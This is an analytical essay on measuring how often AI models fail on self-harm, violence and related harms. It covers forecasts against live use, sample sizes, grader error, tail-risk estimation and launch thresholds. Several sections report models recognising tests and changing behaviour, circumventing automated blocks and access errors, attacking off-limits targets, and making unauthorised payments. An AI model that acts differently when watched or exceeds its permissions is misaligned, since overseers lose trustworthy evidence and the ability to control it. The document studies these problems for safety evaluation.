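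### Self-harm, mental health and violence

The published forecasts allow a check on the harms that most concern this subject. All figures in the table are per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 5.0 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
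| Violence (gore) | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |

The forecast for violent wrongdoing was exact. The forecasts for hate and extremism correctly showed an increase but underestimated it. For self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance, GPT-5.2's old rate predicted the result better than the simulation did. The self-harm error is small enough to ignore. At a rate of 3.7 per 100,000, a sample of 700,000 replies contains about 26 failures, and chance alone could easily raise or lower that number by ten.

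The error on emotional reliance is more serious. Replies that encouraged unhealthy dependence became about two and a half times as common, while the method had forecast a slight decrease. The result of 12 out of 13 excludes this failure because it covers only categories with a comparable set of hard prompts, which emotional reliance and mental health lack. It also excludes self-harm, because the rate never changed by a factor of 1.5, so the method's best-known result provides no evidence about how well it forecasts harm to users in crisis.

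The prediction may have been inaccurate because dependence builds up over many messages, while the simulation replaces only one. The general problems with the test environment could also explain this, and the published figures are not enough to tell which was the cause.

A rate per 100,000 replies is also hard to relate to the people at risk. The best available starting point is still OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) gives a newer total of a billion users. If all of them use ChatGPT every week and the share has stayed the same, 0.15% would be 1.5 million people.

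Dividing the failure rate by that estimate would be meaningless, because the estimate counts people and the failure rate counts replies. Suppose all the self-harm failures occur in conversations about suicide. If one reply in 2,000 belongs to such a conversation, an overall failure rate of 3.7 per 100,000 means that about 7% of the replies in those conversations are unsafe. If one reply in 500 does, about 2% are unsafe. The true figure can't be worked out from the overall rate alone, so OpenAI would need to publish the failure rate within conversations about suicide as well.

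### What a clean sample can rule out

If a developer tests a model on n random conversations and finds no failures, the true rate may still be above zero. With a failure rate of p, the chance of seeing none in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded up. After 100,000 clean replies, a developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3 in 100,000. That bound is only slightly below the self-harm rate OpenAI found for GPT-5.4, so even a test of this size with no harmful replies would not show that a model was much safer. Ruling out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence would take three million clean replies.

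Comparing two models requires large samples too. Suppose the old model gives unsafe help with self-harm in 4 of every 100,000 replies and the candidate in 2. The developer would need about 600,000 replies from each for the expected difference to reach two standard errors. With 100,000 from each, the candidate would quite often look as bad as the old model or worse.

OpenAI does not expect its method to measure failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages contains one failure on average, but 37% of such samples contain none.

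A failure just below the floor of one in 200,000 could still occur about 15,000 times a day in ChatGPT. This estimate uses a total of more than 3 billion user messages a day, which reporter.gr's *OpenAI* gives for a time when the service had about 700 million users. If messages have since grown in line with users, who now number a billion, the figure would be about 21,000. It may be higher still, because OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often over time. These estimates are rough, because the message totals include all of ChatGPT's models and the floor comes from tests of the Thinking models.

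Even a large sample is likely to miss the rarest failures. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend keeping red-teaming and targeted tests for such cases.

### When most flagged replies are harmless

These calculations assume that the grader is always right. When failures are rare, even a very accurate grader can give a badly wrong rate. Suppose that 10 of every 100,000 replies are unsafe, and that the grader catches 90% of unsafe replies (its sensitivity) and passes 99.9% of acceptable ones (its specificity). It catches 9 of the 10 unsafe replies, but also wrongly flags about 100 of the 99,990 acceptable ones. A developer who counts all 109 flagged replies as failures reports about eleven times the true rate.

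Such a grader would also make progress hard to detect. If a new model halved the true rate to 5 in 100,000, the number of flagged replies would fall from about 109 to about 104. A developer would probably attribute that drop to chance.

OpenAI's self-harm grader must raise far fewer false alarms than the grader in this example. It flagged only 3.7 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and false alarms can't outnumber flags, so its specificity in ordinary use was at least about 99.996%. Even so, if it wrongly flags just 2 in 100,000 replies, more than half of the reported self-harm failures are mistakes. Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had validated for its system cards, and they note that the graders may still be imperfect.

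Comparing the forecast with real use after release cannot reveal this problem, because OpenAI uses the same graders both times. If a grader mislabels novelists' scenes as suicide notes, it will do so in both the simulation and real use. The forecast and the measured rate will then agree, but both will be too high.

People can correct part of the error by reading the flagged replies. In the example, someone could read all 109 in a day or two and discard the false alarms. Finding the one real failure that the grader missed is far harder, because it is among the 99,891 replies that passed.

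### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers have no access to OpenAI's private conversations, but they can run the same simulation on public ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators let people use older OpenAI models for free in return for permission to publish their conversations.

Williams and colleagues took 100,000 of these conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply. The resulting forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The forecasts from these conversations correctly identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is useful for data two to three years old, but a method that is wrong more than a third of the time can't be the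 sole basis for calling one model safer than another.

Sheahan and Carroll found that predictions from WildChat were least accurate for behaviours involving tools and long tasks, which hardly appear in it. The conversations are also short, with at most two user messages in about two thirds of their sample and only a single greeting in 3%. Signs of suicide risk that take twenty messages to emerge will seldom appear in such data. People who knew that strangers would read their conversations may also have avoided discussing suicide.

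Even without these gaps, 100,000 conversations are too few to measure the rate of self-harm failures reliably. They would contain about four failures at GPT-5.4's rate and about seven for a model that failed twice as often, and chance often produces a difference of that size.

Outsiders also can't see the models' private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders read when they check for deception. This matters less for harmful content, since a grader can usually tell from the reply alone whether a model wrote, for example, a suicide note.

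Companies cannot share their users' conversations with one another, but public data still allows comparisons between their models. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four laboratories on 10,000 WildChat prompts and had an OpenAI model judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Their ranking agreed almost perfectly with published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in simulated conversations (a rank correlation of 0.97 across the 11 models in both studies). This is surprising, because Petri is meant to look for rare and serious misconduct. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may mostly reflect common faults, such as inventing facts or complying too readily. The sample size supports this explanation, at least for WildChat. At a rate of 4 in 100,000, most models would produce no self-harm failures in 10,000 replies, so such failures can hardly have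 affected the ranking.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Researchers have developed several ways to estimate how often rare failures will occur without running millions of conversations. These methods are based on the fact that a model's replies to the same request vary, so a model that answers a dangerous request safely once may still answer it unsafely on the thousandth attempt.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 openly harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely reply to each request, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, 74% produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. A test that collects one reply per prompt therefore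 misses many requests that will eventually produce a harmful answer if enough people make them.

Ten thousand replies per request is too expensive for routine use, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make a second, unsafe version, collect replies from that, and correct for the difference. With p(x) as the probability that the original model writes reply x, q(x) as the probability that the unsafe version does, and h(x) equal to 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 otherwise, the estimated risk from k replies is

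(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful reply, each such reply counts as one thousandth of a failure. With 500 replies, Angell and colleagues could estimate risks of about one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, so a developer could use it on its own models, but an outsider could not use it on ChatGPT. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless changes in wording could shift the risk by several orders of magnitude. An exact estimate for one version of the farewell letter may therefore be badly wrong for another.

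A developer also needs to know about requests that are not in the test set. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic, extrapolate from the most dangerous prompts in a small sample to the most dangerous ones in a much larger one. For each prompt they measure the probability p that the model misbehaves, and convert it to a score

ψ = −log(−log p)

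They find that the highest score in a sample rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of prompts. In a simplified example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts fails once in 10,000 attempts, and the worst of 1,000 fails once in 1,000. The line implies that the worst of 100,000 will fail about 2% of the time, which gives the developer reason to expect such a prompt before anyone has seen it.

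Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about dangerous substances, using models that are now old. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough for a developer to decide whether to worry, but too coarse to show whether a candidate is somewhat safer than its predecessor. The forecasts also depend heavily on ten data points, and they assume that users send the same kinds of prompts as the test contains. In most of the experiments, "misbehaviour" meant producing a particular sentence or keyword, which is easier to measure than a harmful conversation.

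*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the frequency of rare events without access to the model's internals. Its method breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. If 10% of prompts produce a long reply, 10% of those produce a very long one, and 10% of those an extremely long one, then one prompt in 1,000 produces an extremely long reply. To find prompts that reach the next stage, the method searches among prompts similar to those that reached the previous one. In some cases it needed only 200 replies.

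So far the researchers have applied the method only to replies that are too long or repetitive. Length increases gradually, so there is always a next stage to aim for. A suicide note has fewer intermediate stages, although a grader that scored severity could add some. The prompts are also artificial strings of words, and the researchers warn against treating the results as estimates of how often such replies occur in real use.

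Williams and colleagues propose an approach that would fit more easily into deployment simulation, in which the developer includes more conversations from the risky part of real use and then corrects for the oversampling. Suppose a classifier marks one conversation in 1,000 as possibly about suicide. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain about 100 marked ones. If the developer instead simulated 100,000 marked conversations and the model failed in 4% of them, the developer would have 4,000 failures to study and could calculate that they occur in 4 of every 100,000 conversations overall. The high failure rate among marked conversations would also reduce the problem of false alarms.

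The weakness of this approach is the classifier, which will mark a conversation in which the user says he wants to die but may miss the one with the man who hardly sleeps and wants help with a letter to his sister. The developer would still have to look for failures like that among the 999 in every 1,000 conversations that the classifier doesn't mark.

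## What can a good test result fail to show?

A candidate model may pass 98 of 100 test conversations with the man writing to his sister and still not respond well to real users. It may have detected the test and responded more carefully, or people may use it with different software around it. The grader may have passed replies that do little to help anyone. The developer may also have trained the model on conversations so similar to the test that it does well only on those.

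### Can the model recognise a test?

Evaluation awareness can change a score without any change in how the model treats users. Suppose a model recognises a share s of its test conversations, and fails in a share f₁ of those and a share f₂ of the rest. Its measured failure rate is

R = s·f₁ + (1 − s)·f₂

Suppose a model fails 1% of the tests it recognises as tests and 5% of those it doesn't. If it recognises 20% of the tests, its measured failure rate is 4.2%. A successor with the same two failure rates that recognises 60% of the tests has a measured rate of 2.6%. The developer would report 38% fewer failures, although the successor would treat real users no better.

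Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave a separate copy of the model each complete conversation and asked whether it came from real use or from a test. They also had a monitor read the private reasoning that GPT-5.2 writes before it replies and look for explicit statements that someone was testing its alignment. Another monitor looked for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how the reply will be graded or overseen.

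| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test when asked | States awareness of an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |
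| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

The copy classified similar shares of real and simulated conversations as tests, so deployment simulation seems to give the model few signs that it is being tested. The 5% of real conversations that the copy misclassified came largely from people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

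The figures near 100% come from asking a model directly about a finished transcript, so they don't show that it thinks about being tested while replying. The copy recognised nearly every AIME problem as a test, but GPT-5.2 reasoned about grading or oversight in only 1.46% of them.

None of these tests concerns self-harm or violence, so the figures cannot be applied to tests that do. The copy relied mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file with a particular name, and a conversation about despair has neither. OpenAI's Production Benchmarks come from real conversations and are probably harder to recognise as tests than a maths exam is. Simulated users may be easier to spot, especially if they all resemble the average patient. A developer could check these guesses by running the same three measurements on its self-harm and violence tests.

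Newer models appear to be more often aware that they are being tested, at least in the settings where testers have measured this. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol redo the last step of 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees' past sessions. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the tasks and Sol's in 2.8%. Astra also received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model had voiced awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags, so voiced awareness doesn't explain the improvement.

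Apollo Research, which tests models for strategic deception, found higher rates of test awareness in its own scenarios. Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Because of this awareness, and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

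Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. In simulated cybersecurity exercises run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Astra sometimes attacked targets it had no permission to touch. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute does not yet know whether it would have held back in a real one. A model that takes a suicidal user for an invented character may likewise see no harm in writing his farewell note, so a self-harm test could make a model look less safe than it is, as well as safer.

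On 9 September 2026, six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI expanded the limitations in the card's alignment section to warn that a test with no observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI also advises readers to consider the remaining failures, the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring. These additions concern tests of whether Astra respects restrictions and whether it deceives users. They don't cover the self-harm and violence benchmarks, but the same caution makes sense there.

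OpenAI also clarified that day that it measures metagaming only when the model writes it down. This matters more for Astra than for earlier models, because Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI excluded the tasks in which Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of the test, but this would not remove any tasks in which Astra recognised the test and wrote nothing about it.

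The best remedy so far is to build tests from real conversations, which give the model few signs that it is being tested. But developers also have to invent tests for situations too rare or too new to appear in past conversations.

### Do people use the same system that the developer tested?

Outside researchers usually test a model through the API, the interface for software developers, because they can automate the tests. Most people in distress use the consumer app, which may add classifiers, banners and a system prompt. Transluce obtained special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to compare the two. It found that models were not generally safer in the apps, apart from the banners with crisis resources.

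Several other studies found larger differences. Feldmann and Gosain (2026) gave ChatGPT and Gemini sensitive statements through their web apps and APIs, and the web apps consistently moderated more strictly. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) tried to get harmful answers from several companies' systems and found ChatGPT's app safer than its API. Meta AI's app blocked harmful requests before the model could answer. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) also found large differences between app and API in longer conversations with signs of delusion, and concluded that API tests alone are not enough to assess a chatbot's effect on the world.

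These results don't necessarily conflict. A filter can easily stop an explicit request, but hints at suicide are harder to detect. Transluce also designed many of its simulated users as difficult edge cases. Its finding is also consistent with an app being safer in some respects and worse in others.

Test results can depend heavily on the system prompt. OpenAI tested its models on office tasks that they could complete safely or with harmful side effects, such as unauthorised payments. Without the confirmation policy that users' agents receive by default, the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, caused such effects in 18.8% of cases and the newer one, Astra, in 3.4%. With the policy, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. The policy helped Sol much more than Astra, so testing without it suggests that the new model reduces harmful side effects by about 15 percentage points, when the reduction under the default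 policy is 5 points.

A model's response can also depend on what it remembers. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a user of Ash, a mental health support chatbot, who had explained a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and levels of danger. Later the user wrote only in the code. The separate classifier that scans messages for risk did not react, but the model gave crisis resources because it could interpret the code from the earlier explanation.

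A chatbot that carries information from one conversation to the next could recognise such a code weeks later, or bring back a delusion it had helped a user build. A test conversation that begins with an empty memory measures neither effect. A tester could find out how much memory matters by running the same conversation with and without the record of earlier ones.

Companies also change their systems after launch, sometimes without changing the name that users see. Repeating a test can reveal these changes. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* tested the same API endpoint twice, two months apart. Developers can repeat a test fairly easily because they already have the conversations and the grader. They also know when they have changed a system, which outsiders usually don't.

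### Does a better score mean less harm?

Stamatis and colleagues combined standard tests with an audit of 20,000 real conversations. In one test, they ran ten self-harm and suicide prompts from the Center for Countering Digital Hate 100 times each on seven models, then added a follow-up message that claimed an innocent purpose. The table shows the share of replies that a grader judged harmful.

| Model | First reply | After the follow-up |
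|---|---|---|
| Ash | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.2% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5 | 12.0% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 12.5% | 29.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 12.7% | 58.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.0% | 54.0% |

The 29% for GPT-5.2 is less precise than 1,000 replies suggest, because repeating a prompt gives little information about other prompts. For 17 of 30 questions about suicide in the same study, GPT-5.2 gave a direct answer either every time or never. If its replies to the ten prompts were also all-or-nothing, the effective sample would be ten. The standard error would then be about 14 percentage points (√(0.29 × 0.71/10)), instead of the 1.4 points for 1,000 independent replies. The study's significance tests treat the replies as independent, so they overstate the evidence that the models would differ on other prompts.

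GPT-5.2 looks much safer on other tests. On two older public tests, one with openly unsafe requests and another with repeated attempts to get round a refusal, all the models scored close to 100%. In the forecasting study, OpenAI reports that the Thinking version had a 4.7% failure rate on hard self-harm prompts and 5 failures per 100,000 replies in use. These figures give very different impressions of the model, but they can all be correct because the prompts and the definitions of failure differ.

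### What the 20,000 conversations can show

All the real conversations came from Ash, so the audit cannot show whether 29% overstates or understates GPT-5.2's failures with its own users. Even for Ash, the two parts of the study measure different things. The prompts tested the model alone for harmful content, while the audit checked whether the whole product gave crisis resources to users who mentioned suicide or self-harm. A reply containing a crisis number followed by a farewell note would pass the audit.

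The researchers randomly sampled 10,000 conversations from September and 10,000 from December 2025. A language model marked 800 as possibly about suicide or self-harm, and Ash's classifier had flagged 456 of these. Psychologists read the other 344 and confirmed that 80 were about suicide or self-harm. The Ash model had given crisis resources in 77 of the 80, without help from the classifier. It gave none in the other three, which were all about self-harm without suicidal intent.

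The study reports this as a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 out of 800. But the 800 include 264 conversations in which the psychologists found no risk. Out of the 80 confirmed cases, the rate is 3.75%, which is too pessimistic for the whole product because it leaves out the 456 cases the classifier flagged. If the classifier was right about all of them, the rate is 3 out of 536, or about 0.56%.

To look for cases that the language model had missed, psychologists also read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing how the system had labelled them. Six concerned suicide or self-harm, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. The study concludes with 95% confidence that failures occur in at most 0.5% of all conversations. But only 1% of the sample involved any risk, and among such conversations, six successes out of six are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%, since 0.61⁶ is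 about 0.05. The larger audit makes a rate near that unlikely, but the random sample alone can't rule it out.

One of the three failures may not have harmed anyone. The user had felt an urge to self-harm and later wrote that it had gone away after they talked to Ash. The researchers still counted the conversation as a failure because Ash had not offered crisis resources. That is the right way to apply a rule fixed in advance, but a failed check does not necessarily mean that a user was harmed.

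Ash's good results could also partly reflect avoidance. When asked for online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, it answered directly in 25% of runs, compared with 74% to 100% for the other six models. It rarely gave plain statistics about suicide. Stamatis and colleagues say this could be sensible caution or indiscriminate avoidance, and suggest that clinicians judge which.

Four of the study's six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, the product that did best. A fifth, at New York University, received research funding from the company, though the paper lists no competing interests for him. The paper also says the funders had no role in the analysis, but Slingshot employees helped prepare the data and wrote the first draft. The transcripts are private, so outsiders cannot repeat the audit. The results may still be right, and the paper openly reports failures and the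 weaker results after the follow-up message. But an independent group should repeat the comparison before anyone uses it to choose a product.

### Do any studies follow the users?

Stamatis and colleagues measured what Ash said, not whether users were later better or worse off, and they call for rigorous studies of outcomes. Evidence from the wider field is also limited. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes an August 2026 review of 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots. The reviewers listed 22 kinds of harm, but found it unclear how often chatbots invent facts, show bias or agree too much, and how these behaviours affect users. No study described here links a model's safety test score to what later happened to its users.

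Such a study would be difficult. A company could give two versions of a model to randomly chosen users and compare how many in each group later attempt suicide. If one user in 10,000 did so during the study and the safer version reduced that rate by a tenth, each group would need about eight million people for the expected difference to reach two standard errors. ChatGPT has enough users, but OpenAI doesn't know what happens to most of them after they close the app. A company would also struggle to justify giving people a version it believed was more dangerous.

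Researchers could study more common outcomes, such as whether users contact a crisis line or feel less distressed the next day. This would require fewer participants, but researchers would still have to show that these outcomes predict serious harm.

Some scores are useful without evidence from outcome studies. A developer has good reason to stop a model from writing a farewell note for a user who says he is about to die, even without a trial. Outcome studies matter more where clinicians disagree, for example about whether the model should refuse to write the letter to the sister or keep the man talking. In those cases, a higher score shows that the model follows one policy more closely, but that policy may be mistaken.

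### Has the developer trained the model to pass?

Developers improve a model by finding its failures and training it to avoid them. OpenAI tests its models with adversarial simulated users in long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and says these tests "have enabled continued improvements in safety performance". This is a sensible use of a test, but the more a developer relies on a test to improve a model, the less independent evidence the score gives of how much the model has improved.

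Scores can be inflated even if the developer never trains on the test conversations. Suppose a developer has ten equally safe versions of a model, tests each on 200 conversations and releases the one with the highest score. If the true safe completion rate is 90%, each score has a standard error of about 2.1 points. If chance affects each version's score independently, the highest of the ten will average about 93%, roughly 1.5 standard errors too high. Retesting the chosen version on new conversations would give 90% on average.

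Results from public tests are also harder to interpret because anyone can train a model on the tests. SimpleSafetyTests, one of the two saturated tests in the Ash study, has been public since 2023. Newer models may score near 100% because they are safer or because their training data included the prompts or close copies of them, and the score alone doesn't show which.

To check whether a model has learned to behave safely in general or only on its training prompts, a developer can keep some prompts out of training. If the model scores 98% on prompts like those it trained on and 80% on the held-out ones, much of what it learned is specific to the training prompts. If the scores are similar, memorised prompts don't explain the result. However, both sets may have the same gaps. If one team writes both sets, and the suicidal users in them always reveal their intent within five messages, the model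 can do well on both and still miss the risk when a user takes twenty messages to reach his request.

Developers can also hold out attackers, as OpenAI did for half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak set. Astra gave no unsafe help on 94.7% of the moderate violence prompts. If that score covers both halves equally, the worst case is that every failure was in the held-out half, where Astra would still have given no unsafe help on 89.4% of prompts. Its resistance therefore carries over to at least one unfamiliar attacker. For GPT-6 Luna, which scored 77.0%, the worst case is only 54%, so separate results for the two halves would be much more informative.

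OpenAI also kept the attackers in its multi-turn tests out of training, and it describes them as quite different from those it used in training. It calls Astra's improvement on these tests promising evidence that the model's robustness generalises. But OpenAI chose both groups of attackers, and people outside the company may try approaches that neither group uses.

A stricter method is to write the test after training has ended. OpenAI did this for two tests of whether its models respect restrictions in office work. In the first, an automatic reviewer had just blocked an action, and GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the block in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In the second, the model met a warning or an access error, which Sol tried to get round 64% of the time and Astra 19%. Astra cannot have memorised either test, but OpenAI's training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks,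 so the tests may still resemble what the model practised.

A model may recognise a test as a test even if it has not seen it before, so holding tests out of training doesn't remove the problem of evaluation awareness either. After its agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a cybersecurity test with an off-limits target as bait, and did not create training exercises aimed at this test. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the bait in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, while Astra never did. But OpenAI also found significantly more metagaming in this test than in its simulation of ordinary coding work, and Astra's was largely about whether the task was deliberately impossible.

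A held-out test also loses its value with use. Once developers have studied the failures and trained the next model to avoid them, they need new conversations, preferably from different writers.

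## What result would stop a launch?

No major developer appears to have published a launch threshold for self-harm or violence, meaning a score, fixed in advance, that a model must reach before release. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all describe launch criteria of some kind, but none gives a number for these harms. So if a candidate model passed 89% of the hard conversations about self-harm, readers can't tell whether the developer considered that score good enough or released the model despite considering it too low.

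### What the developers publish

OpenAI says in its account of deployment simulation that it currently uses its Challenging Prompts, also called the Production Benchmarks, for launch decisions. OpenAI's cards for GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-6 Astra both refer to a "safety bar" that the model must meet without system-level safeguards, but neither card gives a number for it.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.708 on gore in July 2026 and OpenAI released it, so any minimum score for gore was no higher than that, unless the company made an exception. OpenAI also seems to allow a new model to score worse than its predecessor. In the GPT-5.5 Instant system card, the scores on violent illicit behaviour are 0.921 for GPT-5.1 Instant, 0.959 for GPT-5.2, 0.925 for GPT-5.3 and 0.934 for GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.3 failed 7.5% of the conversations and GPT-5.2 failed 4.1%. OpenAI may have had different figures when it launched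 GPT-5.3, because it ran the latest versions of the older models for this comparison.

Before OpenAI let employees use Astra widely as a coding agent, it introduced "blocking" alignment evaluations, which are a condition for using the model inside the company. OpenAI describes no equivalent condition for how a model replies to a suicidal user.

Google DeepMind uses the term "launch thresholds" only for child safety. Its September model card, *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), reports that the model met the required thresholds, which expert teams developed to protect children online and to meet Google's own commitments. The card doesn't give the thresholds or the model's results against them.

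For its other content policies, Google compares each model with the one before. On an automated safety test in several languages, Gemini 3.8 Flash did 5.4 percentage points worse than Gemini 3.7 Flash, which Google calls a slight regression. The card gives only the difference. If the score is a violation rate, it might have risen from 20% to 25.4%, or from 1% to 6.4%, and the second rise would make violations about six times as common. Google's staff read the flagged responses and concluded that the losses were "overwhelmingly" either grader errors or not egregious. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), the card from August, gives the same explanation for a 1.17-point worse result on English-language or general text safety.

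Google also has a Responsibility and Safety Council that reviews models before launch, according to Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card*, which covers an image generator. The card also describes specialist teams outside the development team that write and run tests on child safety and other content.

xAI has come closest to publishing a numerical rule. In its framework of December 2025, xAI (2025) set two conditions for deployment. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public test that puts models under pressure to lie. Neither limit covered self-harm, hate or everyday violence. The limit on dishonesty was also lenient. According to xAI's card for Grok 4.20, the older Grok 4 had a rate of 43% and the new model 27%. Grok 4.20 also had a violation rate of 30% on AgentHarm, for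 which xAI had set no limit. xAI wrote that, with safeguards, it did not consider the model significantly riskier than earlier generations.

Both numbers are gone from the version of the framework that took effect on 30 June (xAI, 2026). In it, xAI promises to release a model only if it finds the risks "acceptable". The final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", including how reliable the tests were. The framework concentrates on weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. xAI also tests for everyday harms, and its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) has sections on self-harm and child safety. The company corrected the self-harm results five days after first publishing the card, so a launch rule based on them would have used the wrong figures.

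Anthropic and Meta also have policies on severe risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes both among the twelve it lists. Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* finds that the documents for Claude 4 and Meta's Muse Spark state thresholds and release procedures much more explicitly than those for the older GPT-4. But neither company appears to have published a pass mark for everyday harms. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 even though its harmless response rate was slightly lower than its predecessor's, so the company doesn't seem to treat every regression as a reason to stop a launch.

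Published limits are often vague, even for catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores every company below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate. Many thresholds depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition. xAI's June 2026 change moved further towards vague limits.

### Six possible rules, applied to one update

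A developer could turn the same scores into a launch decision in several ways. As an illustration, the table defines six rules and applies them to OpenAI's update of ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025, using the thirteen scores OpenAI published for the old and new versions. OpenAI has not said it used any of these rules. Here sₖ is the new model's safe completion rate in category k, and bₖ is the old model's.

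| Rule | Release the model only if | Verdict on the October update |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute floor | sₖ ≥ 0.95 in every category | Stop: 11 of 13 categories fail |
| No regression | sₖ ≥ bₖ in every category | Stop: extremism fell from 0.933 to 0.925 |
| No significant regression | No drop exceeds about two standard errors | Almost certainly release |
| Average improvement | The mean of sₖ is higher than the mean of bₖ | Release: the mean rose from 0.746 to 0.878 |
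| Severity-weighted limit | Σ vₖ(1 − sₖ) / Σ vₖ ≤ L, with larger weights vₖ for graver harms | Depends on the weights and on L |
| Expert veto | No reviewer with the power to stop the launch objects | Unknown |

The new model reached the floor of 0.95 only on emotional reliance and on sexual content involving minors, but the old model didn't reach it in any category. If OpenAI had held back the update for this reason, people would have kept using a model that was further from the standard. With a floor of 0.70, the update passes in every category, though its lowest score, on threatening harassment, was only 0.706. The scores alone don't justify choosing one floor over the other. A floor on such difficult conversations also doesn't correspond to any particular failure rate in ordinary use.

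The ban on regressions would have stopped the update because of a very small drop in the extremism score, from 0.933 to 0.925. If both models answered the same conversations once each, the smallest set that could produce those scores has 120 conversations, of which the old model would have failed eight and the new one nine. Larger sets also fit the scores, but the ban could have stopped the update because of a single extra failure.

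A ban on any drop in score is also very hard to satisfy across thirteen categories. If a candidate is exactly as safe as the current model, chance alone decides which scores higher in each category. Assuming no ties and independent results, the candidate's probability of avoiding a drop in all thirteen is 0.5¹³, or about 1 in 8,000. Even a better model with a 90% chance of scoring higher in each category would pass only about a quarter of the time.

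Averaging has the opposite weakness. The October update improved so much on mental health and emotional reliance that it would have raised the mean from 0.746 to 0.807 even if it had failed every extremism conversation. A developer that used this rule alone could release a model that writes propaganda on request, as long as its responses to people in distress had improved enough.

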